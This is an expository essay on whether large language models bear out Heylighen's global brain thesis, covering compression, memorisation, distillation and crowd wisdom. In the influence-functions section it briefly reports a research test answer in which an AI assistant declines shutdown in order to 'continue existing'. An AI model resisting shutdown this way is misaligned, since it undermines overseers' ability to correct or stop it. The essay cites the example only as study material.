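# Large language models as distillations of collective human knowledge, and what they mean for the global brain thesis

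## What is the global brain thesis, and what would it take for language models to bear it out?

The global brain is the intelligence that some systems theorists expect to emerge from all the people on Earth and their machines as they exchange information over the Internet. On this view, the intelligence belongs to the whole network rather than to any single person, company or computer, much as thinking belongs to a brain rather than to any single neuron. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the idea's main advocates, holds the global brain thesis, which is that if anything on Earth comes to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin, it will be this network and not a standalone machine.

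Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to count as evidence for or against the global brain thesis. They acquired most of their abilities from text that many millions of people wrote, which seems to support the thesis. But training produces a file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model with no connection to the people who wrote the text. One can describe a model as a piece of the global brain or as the standalone machine that Heylighen thought impossible, and which description fits depends on what exactly the thesis claims.

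### A brain whose parts are people

In an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for H+ Magazine, Heylighen defined the global brain as the collective intelligence of everyone on the planet together with their computers, sensors, robots and other artefacts, so far as these help to process information. Its function is to solve problems, for individuals and for humanity as a whole. When a person or group does not know how to do something they need to do, the network suggests more or less adequate approaches. More data and better algorithms improve the suggestions, until any one person's intelligence looks small by comparison. His example was a search engine, which returns a ranked list that users can follow down as far as they like.

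P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Global Brain* defines the global brain more briefly as "the distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents as interacting via the ...". In both definitions, people are parts of the system, not just its users or the writers of texts it draws on. Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz wrote in 2017 that the system's intelligence lies in the interactions between its components rather than in any particular component.

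Early defenders of the global brain thesis sharply contrasted their aims with those of artificial intelligence. According to *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web, an online systems theory project that Heylighen helped to run, AI researchers want an independently intelligent system, while global brain researchers want to amplify the intelligence that people and groups already have. The FAQ also claims that starting from the knowledge already in documents and people's heads avoids a bottleneck that had long held back AI, the labour of getting knowledge into the machine. Language models complicate this contrast because their builders started from documents, as the global brain researchers recommended, but produced something much closer to the independently intelligent system that the FAQ describes as AI's goal.

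### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the Internet. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, sorted his predecessors by metaphor: society as an organism, a universal store of knowledge, or a higher level of consciousness. The novelist H. G. Wells belongs to the second group. His *World Brain* (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, open to everyone, with many workers continually perfecting its index and keeping it up to date. He hoped that shared knowledge would end human conflict. His encyclopaedia resembles a language model more than any other precursor of the global brain does, though Wells assumed it would have a permanent staff.

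Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution brings growing complexity and, with it, growing consciousness. He thought the biosphere would be followed by the "noosphere", a planetary network of thought and communication in which humanity would reach a spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, gave Teilhard's philosophy a simpler, more modern form and coined the term "global brain" for it in a 1982 book (the FAQ has 1983). He put much of his hope in meditation. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress applied the idea to the Internet. He argued that complex systems jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough components in fast enough contact, and he pointed to ten billion neurons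 in a brain and almost ten billion people on Earth.

Heylighen dismissed the arithmetic because the accepted count of neurons had since risen to 100 billion. He also argued that Wells and the other encyclopaedists relied too much on planning and underrated the difficulty of unifying knowledge that changes with its context. Teilhard and Russell, in his view, seemed to assume that a global brain would appear if people simply communicated more. Evolutionary biology gave further reason for doubt, because groups of selfish individuals rarely fuse into a larger whole unless something restrains free riders.

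In 1996, Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed a mechanism for a website to adapt its links to how people use it. The author of an ordinary website fixes its links, but their software strengthened or created a link between two pages whenever a reader opened both within a short interval, and it hid links whose weight stayed too low. The rule copies Hebb's account of learning in the brain, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. Readers thus unintentionally teach the web which pages belong together. Heylighen added a second mechanism, stigmergy, in which people coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared medium. His standard example is Wikipedia, where an incomplete article prompts the next visitor to improve it.

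Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996, gave machines a larger role. In his *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), the Internet first develops a mind of its own, and human and machine intelligence later join in a single global brain. Goertzel also described this sequence in an essay, as two phases. In the first, which reads today like a rough description of a chatbot, people deal with a separate Web mind through terminals and headsets. In the second, the Web mind draws most of them in.

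The two founders, Heylighen and Goertzel, never quite agreed, and their disagreement in H+ Magazine is close to the question that language models now raise. Heylighen expected a near-term transition to a radically higher level of intelligence in the form of a global brain. He did not expect superintelligent autonomous computers in the near term, or technical progress at practically infinite speed. Goertzel did expect such computers, and thought some of them would use humanity and the global brain as a platform to start improving themselves and then leave the human domain behind.

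Defenders thought the global brain would be safer than a standalone superintelligence because people would control it from within. They argued that its goals would be whatever its users collectively wanted, much as a market follows demand, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. They added that evolution builds on what already works, so a system with human brains among its parts would extend those brains rather than replace them. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web concedes that markets also produce booms, busts and pollution, and that some regulating body may have to intervene occasionally. A later safety proposal by Goertzel and Joel Pitt included tying advanced AI closely to the global brain.

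### Heylighen's case against the machine alone

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long defence of the singularity hypothesis. As David Thorstad describes it, the hypothesis predicts a discontinuity in history beyond which the fate of humanity depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. He lists I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff and Nick Bostrom among its other defenders. Self-improvement drives the process, as a machine slightly better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs an even better one. Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replies to Chalmers by disputing the assumption that this process could happen inside a closed system.

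Heylighen starts from the situated and embodied view in cognitive science, which treats thinking as part of a continuous exchange with the world. An animal senses, acts, senses what its action has changed and corrects itself, over many channels at once. On this view, intelligence happens in that exchange, so a brain in a vat, without senses or muscles, has lost what made it intelligent.

Heylighen uses Cyc as evidence that putting knowledge into a machine beforehand does not make up for the missing exchange. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand, as statements in formal logic. Decades of labour did not produce a machine with ordinary human understanding. In H+ Magazine, Heylighen made a similar criticism of the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages with formal categories over which programs could reason. The approach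 works for names, addresses and telephone numbers, but it runs into trouble even with professions, because new occupations keep appearing while old ones shift, merge or vanish.

Heylighen attributes much of the intelligence displayed by IBM's Watson, an apparent counterexample to his view, to the human network. In 2011 Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on subjects that no one had tailored to it. Heylighen argues that its engineers collected its knowledge from what millions of people had typed in, for one another and for their own reasons, rather than writing it themselves. He also considers Watson passive because it only responds to questions.

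The remaining part of Chalmers's argument is self-improvement, which seems to need no outside world. Heylighen replies with an analogy from arithmetic. Taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, about 3.16, about 1.78, and so on towards 1. Because the square root of 1 is 1, it is a fixed point, a number x for which f(x) = x. Heylighen argues that a machine that rewrites itself without outside input also approaches a fixed point, because it applies its procedure to its own output and after some rounds produces nothing new.

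Heylighen concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in distributed form, in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. In the H+ Magazine interview, he argues that a system can solve more problems when it interacts with the world at higher bandwidth. The only practical way he then saw to maximise that bandwidth was to use all the sensors and effectors on the planet, meaning every human being with a smartphone, plus devices in the surroundings. He called it a mere matter of hardware whether the software runs on a few computers or across the whole Internet. A model on one company's servers could therefore still count as part of the global brain, provided that its connections to everyone else stay live.

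The arithmetic is the weakest part of the case. Taking square roots shrinks every number above 1, but doubling from the same start gives 200, 400, 800 and so on without limit. The example shows that a closed process of self-improvement can stall, but not that it must, because the dispute is over whether such a process behaves like the square root or like the doubling. A better version of the argument would rest on information. A sealed machine cannot find out by reasoning alone how an experiment came out or who won yesterday's election. It can still work out the consequences of the information it already has, and most of mathematics consists of such consequences.

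Watson is better evidence, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Heylighen drew. Its knowledge came from a human network, but during the match Watson had no Internet connection and used a stored copy. It could therefore use what people had produced without further help from them, at least for the length of a quiz.

Needing to interact with a world also does not imply needing humanity. A robot in a laboratory interacts with a world, as does a program that runs its own experiments. Heylighen argues that humanity is needed because no other channel comes near the bandwidth of billions of people with phones. That may well have been true when he made the claim, but it could stop being true as technology changes.

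### Chollet's version, and a reply

François Chollet, the engineer who created the neural network library Keras, took a related view in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on risks from advanced AI.

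Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, could do little with their gifts. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then be able to build a greater one, any more than a single person can.

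Chollet did not deny that systems improve themselves, as science does when it yields technology, including better instruments and computers, that speeds up further science. But when he restated the argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he maintained that science consumes exponentially growing resources and delivers roughly linear progress, because each improvement in one part of a system exposes a bottleneck in another. He cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. By Chollet's account, significance per unit of time was flat across physics, biology and medicine. Expert ratings are subjective, and a flat trend in human science need not hold for machines. Still, the ratings offer a kind of evidence that the square roots do not.

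Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Human knowledge of Go is spread across a community of players and a vast record of past games, and no person, however talented, could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began from that record. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games, and so without the inherited knowledge that every human player needs. It played against itself and within three days was far stronger than any human.

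He also agrees that every learner needs some experience, but denies that it must need much, and he uses Laplace's rule of succession to show how little can be enough. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads M times and tails N times, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any toss and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule contains no information about any particular coin, yet within a couple of hundred tosses it predicts about as well as a rule tuned to that coin in advance. The objection applies to Heylighen as well as to Chollet, because intelligence may require contact with the world without requiring decades of it or billions of human partners.

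Another example in MIRI's reply counts directly against the global brain thesis. In Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov alone beat thousands of chess players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human minds combine inefficiently, presumably because speech conveys information so slowly, and that beating a thousand people does not require matching their combined brainpower.

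Go, however, is a favorable example for Yudkowsky. A computer can simulate the rules perfectly, so it can easily determine exactly who played better in every finished game. There is no comparable test of whether a new policy will reduce poverty. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and general reasoning and leaves it to his opponents to draw one. Chollet allowed that explosive growth in ability is probably possible to some extent within a specific field, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. A machine may be able to do without people where results can be checked easily and exactly, but it is unclear how much of what matters can be checked this way.

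### What a language model is, and how it runs

Heylighen in 2012 and Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017 were not discussing language models, which combine features of Watson and AlphaGo Zero. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each possible word or word fragment comes next. It does this mostly by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

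Pre-training sets the model's weights, which begin as random numbers. A computer feeds the network passages from a very large collection of mostly human writing, and at each position the network assigns some probability p to the piece of text that actually came next. The computer then calculates a penalty, −log p, which is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The predictions improve over trillions of pieces of text. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook well requires something that functions like knowledge of chemistry, so learning to predict the writing builds its content into the weights.

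Later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. They also use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model attempts a task, such as a proof or a program, and an automatic check accepts or rejects the result. Training then makes accepted attempts more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning descends from AlphaGo Zero, whereas pre-training is closer to Watson because it draws on what people wrote for one another.

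To run the model, a computer loads the weights, reads the user's text, picks the next piece of text according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The weights do not change in ordinary use. They hold only what the model learned in training, so any information newer than the training text has to be in the text the model is processing. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

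Like a language model, the learning web of Heylighen and Bollen stores knowledge in the numerical strengths of its connections, and those strengths come from things people did without meaning to teach a machine. But each visit changes the learning web, so it keeps adjusting for as long as people use it. A language model stays the same after training until its developers choose to train it further or replace it.

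An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model's output can include commands, for instance to search the web, run a program or send a message. The surrounding software carries out each command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task is finished or someone stops it. A model that only answers a question is about as passive as Watson, but an agent acts on other systems and adjusts based on the results, which is at least the outline of the exchange that Heylighen considered essential.

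### What the thesis would need

Language models could bear out the global brain thesis in several senses, and it helps to start with how a model might depend on people.

Dependence for origin means that the model could not have been created without the human network's past work. Watson depended on people in this sense, and so do language models, as long as their training text is mostly human writing. This claim is the easiest to grant but proves the least, since children owe their existence to their parents and regularly outlive them. Only a language system that reached general competence without any human text, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without records of human games, would refute it.

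Dependence for renewal means that the model needs the network's continuing work to stay current, correct its errors or learn new things. Heylighen's argument requires this kind of dependence, because he objected that the closed machine would run out of novelty. It is also the easiest kind to test by experiment. Researchers can train models on their own output and see whether they deteriorate, an effect called model collapse, or let them learn from automatic checks and see how far they get. The results may well differ between mathematics, where a proof checker can stand in for a critic, and current affairs, where somebody has to report what happened.

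Material dependence means that the model needs people to supply its hardware, power, money and legal standing, and to keep the hardware running. Every model has this dependence today, and any standalone superintelligence would also have it on its first day. Its presence therefore cannot decide between Heylighen's picture and Chalmers's, which differ on whether it would last.

Even all three together would not establish the thesis, because a system can depend on a network and still be at least as capable as the network. The thesis says that superhuman intelligence arises only in distributed form. A model that outperformed the best human institutions on isolated hardware, and kept improving there, would refute it, whatever the model's origins. Evidence that the strongest results kept coming from models in close and constant exchange with many people would support it. Some philosophers go further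 and hold that models and their users already make up a global brain, but this claim describes the present network and leaves open what a model could do without it.

Heylighen's claim that a machine without a body stays passive needs a separate test. Language model agents act without bodies, which makes the simple version of the claim hard to maintain. But a person or company usually starts them and sets their task, so a defender can make a narrower claim about where their aims come from and how long they stay active without a prompt. It is also unclear whether a stream of text and tool results is rich enough to replace senses and muscles. Heylighen stressed bandwidth, which can be measured, and a body is only one way to get it.

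The optimism assumes that people stay in control because the system depends on them and they can withdraw. How far this is true depends on what a model needs from people and who would have to withdraw it. If a model needs people only for the text it was first trained on, withdrawal achieves nothing, because the developers already have that text. If it needs new writing to stay current, a strike by everyone who writes would make it go slowly out of date, but it would keep running. Cutting off power and hardware would stop it at once, but only the few firms and governments that control the data centres could do that, not the millions of people whose writing went into the model.

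## In what sense does a model condense the knowledge of many people?

People often describe language models as human knowledge in condensed form. In the personal essay *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, Vasilaki (2025), who studies learning in brains and machines, calls ChatGPT "Collective Knowledge" and a chorus of humanity "distilled into probabilistic form". If that is right, a single file could hold the knowledge in Heylighen's network. How accurate the description is depends on how much of its training text a model retains, which researchers have measured, and on how much of what people know was in that text.

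### What the training penalty rewards

The penalty that drives pre-training, −log p for each piece of text, is known as the cross-entropy loss once one averages it over the training text. Write p for the distribution of texts that people produce and q for the model's probabilities. For a text of n tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the loss is

H(p, q) = E[ Σ −log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

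where the sum runs over the n tokens and E is the average over texts drawn from p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs exactly one.

Knowing facts reduces a model's prediction loss. Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar." If it has learned English grammar and a list of 200 capitals, but not which capital belongs to which country, it can only give each capital equal probability, for a loss of about 7.6 bits. A model that has the fact in its weights can give Ulaanbaatar a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.07 bits. The fact takes up room in the weights, so training tends to store it only if such sentences appear often enough for the reductions in loss to add up.

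General rules save more space because each one applies to many sentences. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) imagines a file of a million worked sums. The smallest version of the file would probably be a calculator program, which would also correctly solve sums that were never in the file.

The loss measures how well a model predicts its training text, not whether that text is true. If nine in ten writers continue a sentence one way and the tenth continues it another way, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whichever is correct. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes models as probability models meant to reproduce the distribution of their training text. Post-training then shifts the model's distribution,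 partly towards what paid human raters prefer.

### Why prediction is compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and the size of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's total loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link through arithmetic coding, a standard method that turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. To encode the paper's example string, AIXI, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part for A, from 0 to 0.45. It divides that part in the same way, keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36, and continues through the remaining letters.

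The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the code's length in bits is about the sum of the penalties. Anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

Delétang and colleagues tested this by compressing a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its size, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3%. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so memorization may explain part of the result. But Chinchilla also compressed grey-scale image patches to less than half their size and recorded speech to roughly a fifth, better than the purpose-built formats PNG and FLAC. Memorization cannot explain those results, because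 the model was not trained on images or speech. It apparently adapted to the patterns in each sample as it went along.

These percentages don't include the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with the compressed Wikipedia file would take about 140 times as much data as sending the original. The method saves space only for terabytes of text, which is about the scale of a training set.

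The compression is also lossless only if someone keeps the code along with the weights. The weights give the probability of each possible continuation, and the code records which one each writer chose. Developers never store this code for the training text. They release or run only the weights, which contain what the model needs to predict people's writing in general, plus whatever specific text it memorized.

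### Two meanings of distillation

Vasilaki uses "distilled" loosely, to mean that many people's writing has been condensed into one model. In machine learning the word has a narrower meaning, which comes from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015): a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model produces for each example. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea of training a compact model to imitate a larger one to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues.

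The student learns from more than the right answer. Suppose a teacher reads "She poured a glass of" and gives water 0.90, wine 0.099 and gravel 0.001. Hinton and colleagues soften such a distribution by dividing the teacher's raw scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 3, the three words get probabilities of about 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. The student can easily learn from these that wine is a reasonable guess and gravel a poor one, which it could not learn from the label "water" alone. It trains at the same high temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

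A human writer gives a model no such probabilities, only the one word she chose. The spread across possible words appears only when many people write in similar situations, so the nearest thing to a teacher in pre-training is the whole population of writers. That is a fair reason to use "distillation" in the loose sense. Distillation in the narrow sense also gives a reason not to assume that the copy must be worse, because a student with the same design as its teacher sometimes ends up better.

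### How much text fits into the weights

A model can keep very little of its training text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 8 billion weights, would hold 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At Llama 3's average of 3.94 characters per English token, that is some 59 terabytes of text, over 16,000 times what the model could store.

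Other figures for the text give a similar answer. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public dataset with the same number of tokens, occupies 44 terabytes, which makes the ratio about 12,000. (Morris and colleagues mention 7 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, but that is less than half a byte per token and is probably a slip.)

Raw size exaggerates the gap, because text is repetitive. If web pages compressed as well as Wikipedia did under Chinchilla, 59 terabytes would shrink to about 5, and 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 1/1,400 of the compressed text. Even that is an overestimate, because weights used to store passages cannot also be used for the predictions that make such compression possible.

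The figure of 3.6 bits comes from much smaller models trained on meaningless text. To measure memorization alone, Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can encode it in fewer bits only by memorizing it. The number of bits memorized grew with the dataset, then levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

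An 8-billion-weight model is 400 times larger than the largest in this experiment, so the 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation. The measured capacity also depends on the set-up, since a similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per weight.

The number of facts a model can store needs a separate estimate. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models stored about 2 bits of these facts per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varying words, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. The models could also answer a question about a person's birthday, so they could do more than recite the biographies.

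Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. This relies on their belief that the roughly 20 billion words in these sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. Nobody has measured this amount. They also worked under ideal conditions. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker in front of the useful text, comparable to a web page's domain name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

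A model that cannot hold a thousandth of its training text may therefore hold a large share of the facts in an encyclopaedia, because the web repeats those facts many times. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less and became better at predicting unseen text. They suggest that a model at capacity has to share information between passages, and so learns what the passages have in common. With enough data, their models could complete passages from the training set word for word no more often than passages outside it. They had carefully removed duplicates from that dataset, so we can infer little from the result about text that the web repeats thousands of times, such as a software licence or a famous speech.

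### What survives, and how blurry it is

Models lose rare facts first. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per weight has grown quickly.

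Li's explanation is that a skill can be encoded more efficiently but an arbitrary fact cannot. If a university was founded in the past 500 years, storing the exact year takes about nine bits, however clever the model's design. Each model thus has a rough cutoff for how often a fact must appear on the web for the model to retain it. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the field and one genuine piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. The straight line may look tidier than it should, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, but the failure on obscure researchers does not depend on that choice.

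A model also loses most information about who wrote what. A claim made by a thousand people takes about as much capacity to store as a claim made by one, but storing each of their names would take more capacity and help the model predict almost nothing. A model keeps an author's name when writers habitually repeat it with the author's words, as they do with Shakespeare.

Chiang's essay compares ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. He begins with a floor plan copied on a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The original labelled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored one label for regions that looked alike. The mistake was hard to notice because the copy was sharp. Chiang thinks chatbots' false statements, known as hallucinations, are errors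 of the same kind.

The comparison fits well for rare facts. In May 2024 Li asked GPT-4o about a hacking contest at his old university. Its answer confirmed that the contest existed, but replaced the names of the challenges, which the model had not retained, with made-up, typical ones. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles, so at least some of the blur depended on how much GPT-4o had retained.

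Chiang's JPEG analogy fits general skills less well. He reports that GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, and that most of its correct sums appear nowhere on the web. A JPEG has no comparable ability, because it only approximates an existing picture. Chiang gave more weight to five-digit sums, which GPT-3 got right only about 10% of the time, and concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. That was a reasonable reading of a model from 2020, but current models do such sums routinely. Chinchilla's results on speech and images are also hard to explain if the model is just a degraded copy of web pages.

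By Chiang's own test, the analogy would stop applying once models wrote text good enough to train new models on. Technical distillation already meets a modest version of this test, because student models learn from a teacher model's output and occasionally surpass it. Whether successive generations of models could be trained on one another's writing alone is a separate question.

### Tracing an answer back to its texts

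If a model mainly pasted passages together, each answer should depend on a few identifiable documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for such documents in models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how adding one more copy of a text to the training set would change the model's weights, and therefore the probability of a given answer. The more the extra copy would raise that probability, the higher the text's influence.

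A few texts had far more influence than most, but the influence was still spread over many texts. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model's typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of texts.

The kind of text that most influenced a model's answer changed with the model's size. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down because it would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and their subjects included Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the passages shared the answer's theme, and included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave and a description of a man close to death in a desert.

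Grosse and colleagues also found a limit that supports Chiang's argument. A training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases were in the opposite order. In such cases the models had learned the order of words in a sentence but not the relation it states, which a reader would understand in either direction.

Earlier research found that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of retraining the network, and Grosse and colleagues accept that theirs measure something more local. They left out post-training, examined only some of the weights and searched a fraction of the training text, so they may have missed stronger influences. Their evidence is also three years old and comes from models far smaller than today's largest, but it is still the most direct support for calling the knowledge in these models "collective". Shalizi concludes from it that someone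 who has a chatbot write a job application enters into a relationship with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier ones, and that influence functions could in principle trace this relationship.

### What never reached the text

A great deal of knowledge was never in a model's training text. In his classic 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy runs mostly on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half empty, rather than on scientific knowledge. No central planner could collect this knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. In his view, prices summarise this knowledge instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Some social theorists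 now count language models, like prices, among society's simplified summaries.

Hayek's point applies to a model's weights with little change. Few people write down which machine sticks in cold weather, and if they did, the note would be out of date before the next model came out. An AI agent can partly get around this by reading a firm's current records while it works, but it then depends on people to keep those records and give it access.

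The philosopher Michael Polanyi described knowledge that people cannot write down. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and his examples include recognising a face among thousands. He also worked out the rule by which cyclists keep their balance, and remarked that knowing it does not help anyone ride.

Researchers dispute how much of this a text-trained model lacks. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review evidence that people build even abstract concepts on bodily experience. They also describe an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot connect its words to the world. Chinchilla's handling of speech shows that patterns learned from text can carry over to other media, but compressing a recording is very different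 from a physical skill such as riding a bicycle. Training on images and video gives models some of what text leaves out, though Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that models combine sensory information differently from people.

Other knowledge is written down but missing from the usual collections. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset made entirely of public web pages, without books or transcripts of speech. Medical files, company correspondence and most government records are not on public pages. Commercial developers add other sources, which Shalizi notes include pirated novels, but they seldom publish a full list.

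Training data represents languages very unequally. The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists its 15 trillion tokens as English. Its companion, FineWeb-2, covers over 1,000 other languages with roughly 3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) puts the multilingual share of Llama 3.1's training data at 8%, less than half the share of computer code. Communities that pass on their knowledge mainly by speech hardly appear at all, and because of the cutoff for rare facts, what little of that knowledge is online is the first thing a model loses.

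The phrase "collective human knowledge" therefore describes where a model's abilities come from but overstates how much the model contains. A model holds what many people have published, mostly in English and in proportion to how often they repeated it, along with skills that go beyond any particular page. Heylighen's network also includes what people noticed this morning, what they can do but not explain, and what they tell only their colleagues. The model's weights contain almost none of this. That gap gives the global brain thesis some support, but only while people remain the main way of finding such things out.

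## Can one model hold the wisdom of a crowd and outperform the people it learned from?

Juries, markets and teams of forecasters often judge better than most of their members, and Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to come from a very large group of this kind. A single model trained on the writing of millions of people might have the same advantage. Whether it does depends on the source of a group's advantage, which is mostly arithmetic.

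### Why groups can beat their members

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority stays at 70% however many there are.

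For numerical estimates there is an exact identity, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised. Write sᵢ for each person's estimate, c for the average of the estimates and θ for the true value:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose a crate weighs 100 kilograms and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The variance of their guesses is 350, so the group's squared error is 25. The average guess, 105, is 5 kilograms off, closer than any of the three guesses.

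The identity guarantees only that the average is at least as good as the typical member. The average can still be less accurate than the best member, much as the thousands of players who opposed Kasparov lost to him. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias. If a faulty scale had led all three people to guess 30 kilograms higher, the variance would still be 350, but the group would be 35 kilograms off.

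### How a model can act like a vote

Pre-training pushes a model to match the distribution of what people write, mistakes included, so one might expect it to perform like an average writer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this in *Transcendence* (2024). If several experts are equally likely to answer each question, a model that imitates them perfectly performs as if it picked an expert at random each time, so its average score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

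Lowering the temperature gets around this limit. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to bring out a teacher model's second choices, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

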